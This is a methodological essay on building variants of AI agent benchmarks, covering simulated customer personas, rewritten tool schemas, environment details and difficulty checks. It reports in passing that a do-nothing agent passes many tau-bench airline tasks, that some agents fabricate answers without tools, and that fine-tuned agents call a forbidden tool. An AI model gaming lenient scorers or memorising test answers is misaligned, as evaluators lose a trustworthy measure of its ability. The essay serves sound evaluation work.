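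In the table, pass^1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass^3 is the chance that three attempts at the same task all succeed.

| Emotion | Patience | Style | pass^1 (%) | pass^3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | High | Clear | 58.3 | 30.0 |
| Angry | High | Clear | 55.0 | 30.0 |
| Calm | Low | Clear | 48.1 | 20.0 |
| Calm | High | Vague | 45.0 | 20.0 |
| Angry | Low | Clear | 46.6 | 25.0 |
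| Angry | High | Vague | 45.0 | 30.0 |
| Calm | Low | Vague | 45.0 | 20.0 |
| Angry | Low | Vague | 40.0 | 10.0 |

Anger alone cost 3.3 points and vagueness alone cost 13.3. That fits the distinction between manner and information nicely, but the experiment is small. The published percentages are consistent with three attempts at each of the 20 tasks, in which case anger cost two passes out of 60 and vagueness cost eight. If the attempts were independent, a 95% interval for the cost of vagueness would run from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 31. (It is probably somewhat narrower, since both customers brought the same tasks.)

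Using all eight rows gives steadier estimates. When each trait's effect is averaged over the other two traits, anger lowered scores by 2.5 points, low patience by 5.9 and vagueness by 8.3. The order is the same, though chance could still account for much of it. All three effects are probably smaller across the full benchmark, because the 20 tasks were chosen for their sensitivity to personas.

The two more harmful traits, impatience and vagueness, both seem to deprive the agent of information. Wang, Peng and colleagues explain that impatient customers leave before they have told the agent what it needs, and that vague customers don't know the technical terms that would help it choose the right tool. They report that anger can also lead the agent to make up answers without consulting its tools. Their scorer also checks the agent's replies for certain keywords, so a customer whose manner invites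 shorter answers could lower the score.

A simulated user's patience is difficult to treat as a matter of manner, because a customer who leaves after three questions changes the task. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained an assistant with simulated users whose impatience followed a simple rule, then tested it with people. The participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, a behavior the rule was not designed to capture. The paper's hypothesis is that people stop answering once they feel they have communicated enough. If so, a simulated customer who leaves after three questions is also a poor imitation of an impatient person.

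Results from newer agents are similar. For *CRAB-Bench*, Wang, Sivaraman and Li (2026) built 200 trip-booking tasks and ran four agents with two kinds of simulated customer. One kind was cooperative, like those in earlier benchmarks. The other was designed to behave more like a person, and varied in communication style, disclosure of information, certainty and reaction to errors. With the second kind, the four agents' scores fell by 14 to 25 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 52% to 32%, and DeepSeek V3.2, the best of the four, fell from 75% to 61%. Wang, Sivaraman and Li found that disclosure was the most damaging of the four dimensions. Impatient customers helped somewhat, because their complaints alerted the agent to its mistakes.

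Although the tasks were new, the agents may have learned during training to depend on the older, cooperative simulated customers. That would also be overfitting, to the simulator rather than the tasks, but the experiment can't distinguish its effect from that of greater difficulty.

### Persona vectors and tau-Trait

A one-line persona such as "you are an angry customer" leaves a lot for the model to fill in. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with 23 settings: six demographic ones such as age and device, twelve behavioural traits such as patience and politeness, and five emotional states that depend on the situation. A named profile gives each behavioural trait a starting value between 0 and 1. The software adds a little random noise, converts the result to low, medium or high, and inserts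 a matching sentence into the prompt. A separate setting controls how the customer words the first request, ranging from short and direct to free of all technical vocabulary.

They generated 64,698 conversations at PayPal, and a judge model decided whether the agent had achieved the customer's goal. For three of the profiles they report success by wording:

| Persona | Simple (%) | Medium (%) | Complex (%) | Vague (%) | Simple to vague (points) |
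|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech-savvy | 72.1 | 68.3 | 61.5 | 54.8 | −17.3 |
| Budget-conscious | 58.4 | 53.7 | 47.2 | 39.1 | −19.3 |
| Error-prone | 61.2 | 56.8 | 48.9 | 36.5 | −24.7 |

Khedar and colleagues report that vague wording lowers performance by 15 to 18 points, but their own figures show a drop of 17 to 25. They also conclude that persona and wording have separate, additive effects. The figures don't support this very well, because the tech-savvy customer's lead over the error-prone one grows from 10.9 points with simple wording to 18.3 with vague wording. An error-prone customer who also starts vaguely seems to cause more trouble than the separate effects of the two traits combined. So a designer can't measure the difficulty of each trait once and add up the results for a new combination.

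Agents also did worse with complex openings than with simple ones, even though complex openings give them more information. For example, "Dispute this charge" contains less information than a sentence with a date and a complaint about a missing parcel. Perhaps a more detailed request gives the judge more to fault in the agent's response. Designers can't assume that more facts always make a task easier.

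Across all eight profiles, success ranged from 51.2% to 67.0%. The profiles differ in what the customer knows as well as in how she talks, so this spread can't be attributed to manner alone. The tech-savvy profile, for example, has high settings for domain knowledge and digital literacy. The noise also makes it harder to create matched variants. At the default setting it moves 14.7% of traits into a different band, so two customers with the same label can get different instructions. A designer can turn the noise off, or draw the values once and reuse them. Khedar and colleagues acknowledge that they have not had people assess how realistic the customers' messages are, so some of the spread may come from quirks of the simulation.

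Tau-Trait adds traits to the simulated customers in tau-bench, using a tool called TraitBasis to produce their behaviour. According to *CAST*, it also extends the tasks from retail and airlines to telecoms and telehealth, and is meant to test robustness, personalisation and fairness. The new tasks may not be as hard as the old ones, so a difference between an agent's overall scores on tau-bench and tau-Trait could come from the change in subject, the personas or both. To isolate the persona's effect, a designer would have to run the same retail or airline tasks with and without the trait, and then check whether the trait had changed what the customer disclosed.

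### Simulated customers and real ones

All of these experiments compare one simulated customer with another. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tau-bench tasks that they gave to 31 simulated customers. Three people attempted each task, and the agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models playing the customer produced success rates above the rate with people.

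The simulated customers were wordier, more polite and more forthcoming than real people. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's. In one task about returning an air purifier, the customer simulated by GPT-4o gave the name and postcode in a full sentence, explained that they didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. The real person typed the name and postcode as a fragment and took eight turns.

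The participants were paid to play a role and were all in the United States, and real customers with their own money at stake might behave differently. The scorer is also a rough measure of whether a customer got what she wanted, since participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the runs that it rejected.

Still, a gap of up to 14 points with the same tasks, tools and agent shows roughly how much the customer alone can matter. It also means that the usual simulated customer is unusually easy to deal with. Making the customer more like a real person is likely to lower the score, even for an agent that has never seen the benchmark.

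Prompts don't reliably produce the customer they describe. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional ones fell from 1.3% to 0.7% despite the request for frustration. Overall similarity to people dropped from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. A stable score under an angry persona means very little if the simulated user doesn't sound angry, so the designer has to check how the user speaks in the transcripts as well as the facts it gives.

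### Are hard customers a fair test?

Some developers want personas to make the task harder. *AgentWorld* (2026), which builds simulated users from five personality traits, notes that most testing tools vary the task but not the user. For example, a request to transfer $50 to a friend leads to a very different conversation when the user is impatient and sceptical. The results with real people support this. Shops have customers who write in fragments and forget their order numbers, so an agent that needs customers to be patient and articulate isn't ready to work there.

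This is a convincing reason to test agents with difficult customers before releasing them. But it doesn't help explain a score drop, since a designer can mistake the effect of added difficulty for overfitting. The mistake is easier to make when the customers are realistic, because the score on the harder test then looks like the true one.

Overfitting and robustness therefore need separate scores. Customers who differ only in manner can go into the test of overfitting, once a reference group has found them no harder than the original. Customers who withhold facts, lose patience or change their minds belong in the test of robustness. They can still provide some evidence about overfitting if the designer uses the same difficult customer in the public tasks and in a similar unpublished set. If the customer makes both sets harder by the same amount, something else must explain a larger fall in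 scores on the public tasks.

Changing only the user's manner does little to disguise the task. The curt lamp customer still gives order 4471, and the right outcome is still a refund on it, so an agent that memorised the answer passes whatever her tone. To catch a memorised answer, the designer also has to change the order, the goods or the subject. A change of manner can expose narrower problems, such as a prompt that a trainer tuned to the polite full sentences of one simulator.

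## Changing the tools

The agent settles the lamp customer's request by calling `refund_item` or `exchange_item`, however she speaks. An agent trained on the public test may have called these tools thousands of times, always under the same names and in the same format. A designer can rename or rearrange the tools to test whether the agent has learned what they do or has only memorized the calls.

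An agent learns about its tools from a tool schema, which lists each tool's name, description, and argument names and types. The lamp shop's schema might describe `exchange_item` as "swap an item for the same one in another colour", with the arguments `order_id` and `new_colour`. To use it, the model writes `exchange_item(order_id=4471, new_colour="blue")`, and the surrounding software runs the call and returns the result. The shop could instead offer the exchange under another name, or as one option of a larger tool. Companies make such changes in live systems too. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studies agents whose tool interfaces change after release while the tools still do the same things.

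### Rewriting a schema and checking the result

In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built software that automatically rewrites a tool schema and checks that every task still has the same solution. The software starts from the native schema, which contains the tools as the environment's designer first defined them. Each valid call to one of these tools corresponds to a native action, which records the operation and its arguments but not how the agent expressed them.

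Nine operators rewrite the schema. Each is a general kind of change, and a method fixes its details, such as which tools to merge. The operators fall into three families:

| Family | Operator | In the lamp shop |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools exist | Merge | One tool, with an argument that selects the operation |
| | Split | `exchange_for_blue` and `exchange_for_red` replace the colour argument |
| How a tool looks | Nest arguments | The order number and colour go inside one `options` object |
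| | Rename | `exchange_item` becomes `shop_exchange_item`, or a meaningless code |
| | Strip descriptions | Only names and argument types remain |
| | Reorder arguments | The colour comes before the order number |
| How many calls an action takes | Transaction | The agent begins an exchange, writes each argument separately, then commits |
| | Reference resolution | The agent sends "blue" to a lookup tool and passes on the code it returns |
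| | Schema discovery | The agent has to ask which operations exist and what arguments they take |

An adapter translates the agent's calls back into native actions and runs them. Different sequences of calls can lead to the same native action, since an agent may write the colour before the order number or correct itself after an error.

Finally, a validator replays a reference solution. The operator translates the solution into calls under the new schema, the adapter runs them, and the validator checks that the decoded actions match the originals and that the environment ends in the same state. In about 50,000 such checks, Liu, Tan and colleagues found three programming errors before they ran any models, and none afterwards.

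These checks cover only correct solutions, so the designer should also replay wrong ones and shortcuts, as with the library task. For example, an exchange that the agent begins but never commits should leave the shop's database unchanged.

### One exchange, three new schemas

In the version of the lamp task where blue is in stock, an exchange is correct. With the original tools, the agent calls `get_order`, `get_stock` and `exchange_item`, then tells the customer.

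In the renamed version, the agent makes the same three calls to `find_purchase`, `check_inventory` and `swap_product`. In the merged version, it makes all three to a single tool, `shop`. To make the exchange, the agent sets `operation` to `exchange_item` and fills in `exchange_item::order_id` and `exchange_item::new_colour`, leaving the other operations' arguments empty.

In the third version, only the exchange works differently. The agent calls `begin_exchange` and receives a transaction number. It passes that number to `set_exchange_order` along with 4471, then to `set_exchange_colour` along with "blue", and finally to `commit_exchange`. The order doesn't change until that last call.

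| | Tools offered | Calls needed | New ways to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | – |
| Renamed | 4 | 3 | Calling a tool by its old name |
| Merged | 1 | 3 | Calling `exchange_item` directly; filling in another operation's arguments |
| Begin, write, commit | 7 | 6 | Inventing or losing the transaction number; committing too early; never committing |

The adapter decodes the exchange in all four versions to the same native action, so the database ends up with the same blue lamp on the same order. But an agent can score lower on a version that needs more calls even if it hasn't overfitted. If it gets each call right 97% of the time, independently, and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete about 91% of tasks that need three calls and 83% of tasks that need six.

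Liu, Tan and colleagues call all their variants equivalent because each preserves the actions and the outcome. A test of overfitting must also preserve other things, including the number of dependent steps. In the lamp task, renaming changes only the surface, but the transaction adds three dependent steps and so changes the task's structure, even though it leads to the same result.

### How much the schema matters

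To measure the effect, they wrote 12 invented subject areas, such as thermostats, home security and calendars, with 168 native operations and 2,748 tasks. Of these tasks, 585 need one native call, 1,747 need several independent calls, and 416 need calls that depend on earlier ones. Each task is a single request with no follow-up conversation. They ran nine open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) on 32 schemas, including the native one, and two closed models on 13. An attempt passed only if the agent's native actions matched the required ones exactly. When a call broke the schema's rules, the agent received an error message and could try again.

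Across all eleven models, success ranged from 0% to 97%. Gemma-4-12B had the largest drop of any single model, from 79% with the native schema to 0% when the tools in each subject area were merged into one. The two closed models each varied by 32 points between schemas.

Most changes to how a tool is presented had little effect on scores. Nesting arguments, removing descriptions and reordering arguments changed every open model's score by at most 4 points. Replacing the names with meaningless codes cut Qwen2.5-7B's score from 54% to 27%, but changed the others' scores by at most 3 points, since the descriptions still explained each tool. Removing both names and descriptions would presumably have lowered scores much more.

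Qwen3-4B's score fell from 77% to 70% when tool names had their subject area as a prefix, almost entirely because the model also saw a longer list of tools. This variant showed it all 168 tools at once instead of the 13 to 18 from one subject area, and the model scored 71% when all 168 tools kept their original names.

Full merging is much less predictable. Liu, Tan and colleagues report a median loss of 19 points across the nine open models (their detailed table gives 17), but individual losses range from 1 to 79. The layout of the merged tool's arguments also matters. In the flat layout, used in the lamp example, every argument is labeled with its operation. The nested layout, common in real software, puts the arguments of all operations into one shared object. The union layout has a separate object for each operation, and the agent chooses an operation by filling in its object.

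| Model | Native schema (%) | Merged, flat (points) | Merged, nested (points) | Merged, union (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77 | −41 | −45 | −74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | −5 | −28 | −24 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79 | −79 | −55 | −3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84 | −1 | −64 | −2 |

No fixed correction for merging would work, because a layout that sharply lowers one model's score barely affects another's. Scores also depend on how the operations are grouped. With twelve merged tools covering all 168 operations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60% when each tool held related operations and 14% when operations were grouped at random. Splitting tools into many narrower ones was mostly harmless.

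Some of the largest losses came from spreading an action over several calls. Qwen3-4B's success fell from 77% to 28% with transactions and to 7% with schema discovery, but did not fall with reference resolution. The newest open models handled all three. In a separate experiment, replacing one combined lookup with a chain of three lowered Qwen3-4B's success by 86 points. A schema can also make a task easier. Showing the model only the actions legal at that moment raised its success by about 9 points.

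How agents failed usually depended on the schema. With fully merged tools, the software rejected their calls and they never recovered. With transactions, they mishandled the transaction number, and with schema discovery, they often supplied wrong values without noticing. Automatic rules labeled these failures, and three language models checked a sample. When most of the models agreed on a label and had enough information to judge, the automatic label matched theirs 77% of the time. The labels can therefore show broad patterns, but they aren't reliable for a single run.

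Many of the failed calls had the right content in the wrong form. Liu, Tan and colleagues reran the fully merged tasks and executed any call whose meaning the adapter could recover, even if it broke the schema. Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 69 points and Qwen3-4B gained 38. These models kept calling tools such as `set_thermostat` directly, although they were now only options inside larger tools.

The tasks were new, so the models can't have memorised them, although the result looks just like overfitting. The models had probably learned a general habit of calling a function by its name. If a designer had merged the tools of a public test and seen Qwen3-30B-A3B lose 70 points, the transcripts would have seemed to confirm that it had memorised the old schema.

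### The same changes on existing benchmarks

The invented tasks are simpler than most agent benchmarks, so Liu, Tan and colleagues also rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks: τ²-bench (a successor to tau-bench with customer-service tasks), BFCL (function calling), AutomationBench (office automation) and MCP-Atlas (work across several services). The table shows Qwen3.5-27B's native score on each benchmark's own scale, multiplied by 100, and the change in points under some of the variants.

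| Schema | τ²-bench airline | τ²-bench retail | BFCL | AutomationBench | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native score | 78 | 47 | 73 | 53 | 54 |
| Arguments reordered | −6 | −5 | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| Arguments nested | +4 | +3 | −4 | −1 | −9 |
| Names prefixed | +8 | −3 | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| Descriptions removed | +2 | +5 | −23 | −11 | −7 |
| Fully merged | −16 | −30 | −67 | −44 | −26 |
| Transaction | −10 | −10 | −3 | −4 | +1 |

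Merging again lowered the score substantially, even though it lowered this model's score by only 1 point on the invented tasks. One likely reason is that the software now dropped invalid calls without returning an error message or allowing a retry. But the tools and tasks were also different, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the extra loss came from the missing retries. A designer who changes the schema should still keep the rules for errors and retries the same.

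In the main text, they state that changes to how a tool looks stayed within 10 points of the native score for this model. Removing descriptions changed the score by more than that on BFCL and AutomationBench. They acknowledge the BFCL exception in the appendix and explain that BFCL's tools rely on their descriptions. The smaller Qwen3-4B also lost 23 points on BFCL when the tool names had prefixes. An operator that is harmless on one benchmark can therefore lower scores on another. The airline test provides little evidence either way because it has only 50 tasks and a standard error of 6 to 7 points.

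### Agents that did learn the names

A schema change can still reveal overfitting. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had trained on recordings of successful runs in the same environments. They changed only the names of the actions, once to synonyms and once to meaningless symbols, and kept the descriptions. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the score of AgentLM-14b, one of the trained agents, fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and to 3.1 with symbols.

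Their most useful comparison is of the same model before and after training, because the untrained model shows how much harder the new names are. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B, with the two renamed versions averaged:

| Environment | Before training: original names | Before training: new names | After training: original names | After training: new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 46.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 37.0 |
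| SciWorld (science experiments) | 60.1 | 53.0 | 86.2 | 63.3 |
| WebShop | 10.8 | 13.9 | 86.4 | 82.6 |

In ALFWorld, training improved the score under the old names and reduced it under the new ones. In SciWorld, the gain shrank from 26 points to 10. In WebShop, nearly all of the gain remained, so training on a test's own environment can also teach skills that don't depend on the names.

The transcripts help explain the losses. When Gu and colleagues renamed WebShop's `click` action to `press`, a trained agent kept writing `click` even though it was told which actions were valid. Untrained models almost never used the old names. This comparison is needed to link the error to training, because Liu, Tan and colleagues found a similar failure to adapt in models that had never seen the tasks.

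Gu and colleagues also devised a test that doesn't require two equally hard versions. They offered each action under both its old name and a synonym, reversing the order of the two names in half the runs, and counted how often the agent chose each. If the agent used the old name *o* times and the synonym *s* times in a task, its preference ratio was (*o* + 1)/(*s* + 1). Their Interface Reliance score is the geometric mean of this ratio over all tasks, and a score of 1 means no preference. In ALFWorld, GPT-3.5 scored 0.96 and the trained AgentLM-70b scored 9.91.

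The two tests don't always lead to the same conclusion. AgentLM-70b showed no preference for the old names in WebShop (0.93), yet its success fell from 50.2 to 2.3 with synonyms and to zero with symbols. So the preference test can support a finding of overfitting, but a score near 1 doesn't rule it out.

Renaming also hurt some models without this training. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 36.2 to 1.25 on one version of WebShop with symbols as names, and from 21.9 to 6.7 on another with synonyms. Models without this training were mostly stable, as Gu and colleagues say, but a designer still has to check each set of names.

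Agents can overfit to more than tool names. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a model trained with one piece of agent software starts to produce unreadable calls when the call format changes. In *Orchard* (2026), coding agents solved 53.5 to 57.9% of tasks with the software they had trained on and 19.0 to 28.0% with different software. Swapping the software changes the call format, the layout of results and the conventions for each turn all at once, so these figures can't show which of them the agents had learned too narrowly.

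### Noise, distractors and failures

Other tests change the tools to make the work harder. For *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 199 single-request tasks from five existing benchmarks, under 22 kinds of disturbance.

| Disturbance | In the lamp shop | Typical drop |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy or reworded text | The customer types "exchagne" | Under 5 points |
| Distracting tools | A second `exchange_item` appears with the wrong arguments | 10 to 20 points |
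| Misleading tool information | A wrong tool has the name `exchange_item_fast` | About 40 points |
| Failures while running | The first call returns "Tool execution timed out" | About 30 points |

Only the first group resembles a surface change, and even there a bad typo can remove information. A distracting tool adds a choice the original task didn't have, and a timeout makes the agent decide whether to retry. With 199 tasks, the margins of error on most of these drops are around 7 points for each model, so the small effect measured for noisy text may not be real.

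The disturbances are realistic, and Zhou, Yuan and colleagues link each one to a bug report or an earlier study. A shop should want to know whether its agent gives up after one timeout. When they analyzed one small model's failures after such errors, they found that the agent made no second call in 47% of cases. But these disturbances belong in a test of robustness, as does a customer who withholds facts.

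*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark from Apple, already included both kinds of change. It has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools for things like messages and reminders. It adds distracting tools and, separately, makes tool names less informative or removes descriptions and argument types. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 67.2 with no distracting tools and 58.8 with all tools available, while GPT-4o lost only 2.5 points. As in the newer experiments, the models had different weaknesses.

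Changing tools can also cause scoring errors. Their scorer checks milestones, events that must occur during a run, such as a new message in the database. Some milestones require a call to a particular tool, such as `search_contacts`. If a designer renames that tool without changing the milestone, a correct run will lose marks. Scoring the decoded native actions avoids this.

A designer can also keep a tool's name and change what it does. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a familiar tool a new description that forbade its use. A model fine-tuned on successful runs lost 50 to 68 points, depending on the length of training, and often called the forbidden tool anyway. Like the edited Terminal-Bench task that contradicted a hidden rule, this directly tests whether an agent reads its instructions. But the model lost 30 points even before fine-tuning, so the difficulty of the test itself caused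 a large part of the drop.

### User names, folders and operating systems

An agent also sees details of its environment that nobody meant as part of the task. In Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026), Waldek Mastykarz describes a test of which cloud provider coding agents choose when the instructions don't specify one. The test ran under the user name `azureuser`, which appeared in every file path, and the agent chose Microsoft's Azure. The testers couldn't tell whether it would have chosen Azure without that user name.

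Mastykarz also reports that agents skipped authentication and simplified error handling when the folder name contained a word like `test` or `poc` (for "proof of concept"). Given the same request, one model wrote its program in Python on Linux and in Microsoft's .NET on Windows. An agent may also correct its code before the first run if the machine has a tool that reports errors as the agent writes. The article gives no figures, so it doesn't show how often these effects occur.

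A designer can introduce such differences by accident when building variants. If the original lamp task runs in `/workspace/shop` and the new one in `/home/tester/lamp-variant-test`, the second path might make the agent less careful. The article recommends using a neutral path such as `/workspace/project` and recording the operating system and software versions for every result. When comparing the original with the variant, the two records should match except for the intended change.

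### Which changes to use

To test for overfitting, the designer should make the smallest schema change that breaks a habit the agent could have learned in training, while keeping the number of calls, the information available and the choices at each call the same. Usually this means replacing tool and argument names with ordinary synonyms, keeping the descriptions, and perhaps reordering the arguments. Reordering alone is easy, but it may be too small a change to disrupt an agent that has memorised the names.

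The designer should first try each set of names on a reference group and drop any set that lowers the group's scores by more than the agreed margin. Liu, Tan and colleagues found that about 100 tasks per schema were enough to rank schemas by difficulty fairly well. Using several sets of names helps, because a trainer can teach an agent any single one.

Merged tools and multi-call protocols are better kept for a separate test of robustness. A designer who still wants to include them can introduce the changes in stages. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) does this with ALFWorld's 13 tools, first renaming them all (`Go` becomes `NavigateTo`) and then merging them into 5. If an agent's score falls at the first stage and the reference models' scores don't, overfitting is a likely explanation. If the agent's score falls only at the second stage, the merged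 tools may just be harder to use.

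## Checking difficulty by structure and with human solvers

A designer who changes a task's subject, customer or tools still has to check that the variant is as hard as the original. Showing that the two have the same structure isn't enough, because psychologists have found that the same puzzle can be harder for people when it comes with a different story.

### The Tower of Hanoi with monsters

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and, in its short form, three disks of different sizes. John Hayes and Herbert Simon wrote versions of it in the 1970s about monsters holding globes. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, list the rules of two of them:

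| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Move one disk at a time | Pass one globe at a time | Change the size of one globe at a time |
| Take only the top disk from a peg | A monster with two globes may pass only the larger | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster may change its globe |
| Never put a disk on a smaller one | Never pass a globe to a monster holding a larger one | Never change a globe to the size of a larger monster's globe |

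In Monster Move, the monsters stand for the pegs and the globes for the disks. In Monster Change, the monsters stand for the disks and the three globe sizes for the pegs. Large and small swap roles in both versions. Each version has 27 legal arrangements, connected in the same way.

People took about twice as long to solve Monster Change as Monster Move. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon then tested a wider range of versions for *Why Are Some Problems Hard?* (1985). The hardest took an average of 29.39 minutes, 16 times as long as the 1.83 minutes for the easiest, which was the original with pegs and disks. Lewis and Spoor, in *Thinking With a Mouse* (1993), attribute times of this size to an earlier paper by Hayes and Simon, so the two averages may come from different experiments.

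Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon explained the differences mainly by memory load and by how hard the rules are to learn. In one experiment, they briefly showed people single moves and timed how long people took to judge whether each was legal. In Monster Move, people compared two globes faster when one monster held both than when two monsters held one each, because in the second case they had to remember one globe's size. In Monster Change, they had to imagine a globe's new size before comparing it.

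Slower judgements alone could not account for a 16-fold difference. People who are still struggling to remember the rules can't plan two moves ahead, so the solvers at first moved slowly and ended up no closer to the goal. The harder versions mostly prolonged this phase. Once solvers knew the rules, they finished in a quick run of about five moves, whatever the version.

Counting moves would not have shown much of this. In the data Kotovsky and Kushmerick report, people made an average of 15.5 legal moves in each monster problem, but more illegal moves in Monster Change (12, against 8.5 in the other problem).

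Lewis and Spoor prefer another explanation, that people have no everyday sense of how objects behave when they change size on the spot and so can't picture the moves. When they put Monster Change on a screen where a click changed a globe's size, students took about half as long as with pencil and paper. But their six pencil-and-paper students averaged 42 minutes, while a similar group in the 1985 study took 14. Testing an original problem and its variant on separate groups can therefore produce a large difference that comes only from who is in each group.

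Changing a task's story does not always change its difficulty. When psychologists replaced the missionaries and cannibals in a river-crossing puzzle with elves and men, they found no measurable effect on solution times or the number of moves. It is hard to tell in advance whether a variant will change the difficulty, so the designer has to test it, starting with the checks that take the least effort.

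### Replaying the reference solution

The first check is to run a known solution to each form and confirm that the scorer accepts it, as with the rewritten tool schemas. This catches broken tools and wrong answer keys, but the scripted solution can pass even on a task that no agent could solve.

Ivan Bercovich, a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, warns in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) against reference solutions that go straight to the answer, because their writer may be using knowledge that the instructions don't contain. He wants the solution to run commands that reveal the problem before it applies the fix.

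Suppose the writer of the library task forgets to put the loan number in the customer's instructions. A script that calls `waive_fee` on loan 4471 still passes, because the script's writer typed in the number. So the designer should trace every value in the script back to the instructions, the customer or the output of an earlier call.

### Comparing the structure

Next, the designer compares the features that determine how much work there is. This is how the lamp task might compare with a careless draft in which a hotel guest wants a double room instead of a twin, or a refund if there is none:

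| Feature | Lamp task | Hotel draft |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps | Order, stock, refund, message | Booking, rooms, refund, message |
| Branching | Two decisions: is the order recent, is blue in stock? | Four: is the booking recent, and is any of three kinds of double room free? |
| Facts needed | Three from the customer, three from the tools | Three from the guest, five from the tools |
| Number sizes | 12 days against a limit of 30 | 291 hours against a limit of 720 |
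| Length of policy | 40 words | 130 words |

The hotel draft has the same number of dependent steps and the same outcome, but it differs in all the other rows. The designer can fix it by offering one kind of double room, giving the limit in days and cutting the policy.

The checklist should also cover the required output format. Bercovich calls it clerical difficulty when an agent fails because it put a dollar sign in a field that should hold a plain number. If only one form requires amounts in a particular format, agents can lose points on that form for a reason unrelated to the subject.

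Monster Move and Monster Change would match on nearly every row of such a table, so matching rows don't prove equal difficulty. But a mismatch is a good reason to revise a variant before paying anyone to solve it.

### Larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic

Number sizes, seemingly the most trivial row, caused a dispute about *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, mostly at Apple, turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics questions, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, making 50 sets of 100 problems. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and scores also varied between sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns from training instead of reasoning.

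In one of the original problems, a child has 62 toys: 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 rings and some bouncy balls. The answer, the number of balls, is 14. The template draws the total from between 100 and 500 and the answer from between 85 and 200, so it can't reproduce the original problem, and the total is always larger. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) raised this objection in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*. A model that makes more mistakes with larger numbers would lose points even if it had never seen GSM8K.

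They also argued that chance could explain much of the variation. If a model gets 80% of such questions right in the long run, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of up to 4 points. Among 50 sets, the best and worst scores would differ by up to about 18 points by chance alone. For most individual models, the drop from the original questions was also too small to rule out chance.

When Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant statement to each problem in the original study, some models lost far more accuracy than larger numbers or luck could explain. But this change tests robustness, because it gives the solver something new to ignore. Changing only the names lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers did. That result fits both memorization and harder arithmetic as explanations, since new numbers interfere with recalling an answer and also change the calculation.

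A designer can avoid the dispute by drawing the new numbers from the same range as the originals and checking that the sums involve about the same number of digits and carries.

### Agents that do nothing, or the wrong thing

The checks so far concern the task. To compare the scoring, the designer runs scripted agents that ought to fail.

The simplest of these does nothing. Zhu reports in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that such an agent passed 38% of the tasks in tau-bench's airline test, while o3-mini-high, a reasoning model from OpenAI, passed 35%. In one kind of task, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns an empty answer also leaves it unchanged, so the scorer passes both.

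A do-nothing agent that passes 38% of 50 airline tasks passes 19. Suppose a designer rewrites them as railway tasks and the agent now passes only 12. Either the mix of refusals and actions has changed or the new scorer is stricter, and either would affect an honest agent's score. If the do-nothing agent still passes 19, the two versions match on this measure, but those 19 tasks are of little use for measuring overfitting in either version, because an agent can pass them without remembering or working out anything.

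Agents that act wrongly test other parts of the scorer. For the lamp task, the results should be:

| Scripted agent | Blue out of stock | Blue in stock |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Fail | Fail |
| Always refunds and tells the customer | Pass | Fail |
| Refunds but doesn't tell the customer | Fail | Fail |
| Promises a refund but doesn't make one | Fail | Fail |
| Refunds this order and another one | Fail | Fail |

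The library scorer should produce the same table. If the fourth agent passes there, perhaps because the writer forgot to set a fee and there was nothing to waive, the library task is more lenient.

The scorer also has to accept correct solutions that differ from the reference. Bercovich describes a Linux file permissions task in which one group of tests checked whether users had the intended access, and another inspected the permission settings directly. The second group might reject different settings that work just as well.

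Some tasks need several replays because a correct solution can give different results each time. Bercovich ran his own task, which trains a model of word meanings, 25 times. The expected word was always in the top 75 results, but it ranked anywhere from 1st to 40th. A scorer that required a top-20 rank would sometimes reject a sound solution. A designer who replayed each form of the task only once could mistake that rejection for a difference between the forms.

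### Having people solve both forms

People can then attempt both forms in random order, using the same tools and rules as the agent, while the designer compares their success rates and solving times. Two forms with the same success rate can still differ in solving time as much as the monster problems did, and an agent working under a limit may fail the slower one.

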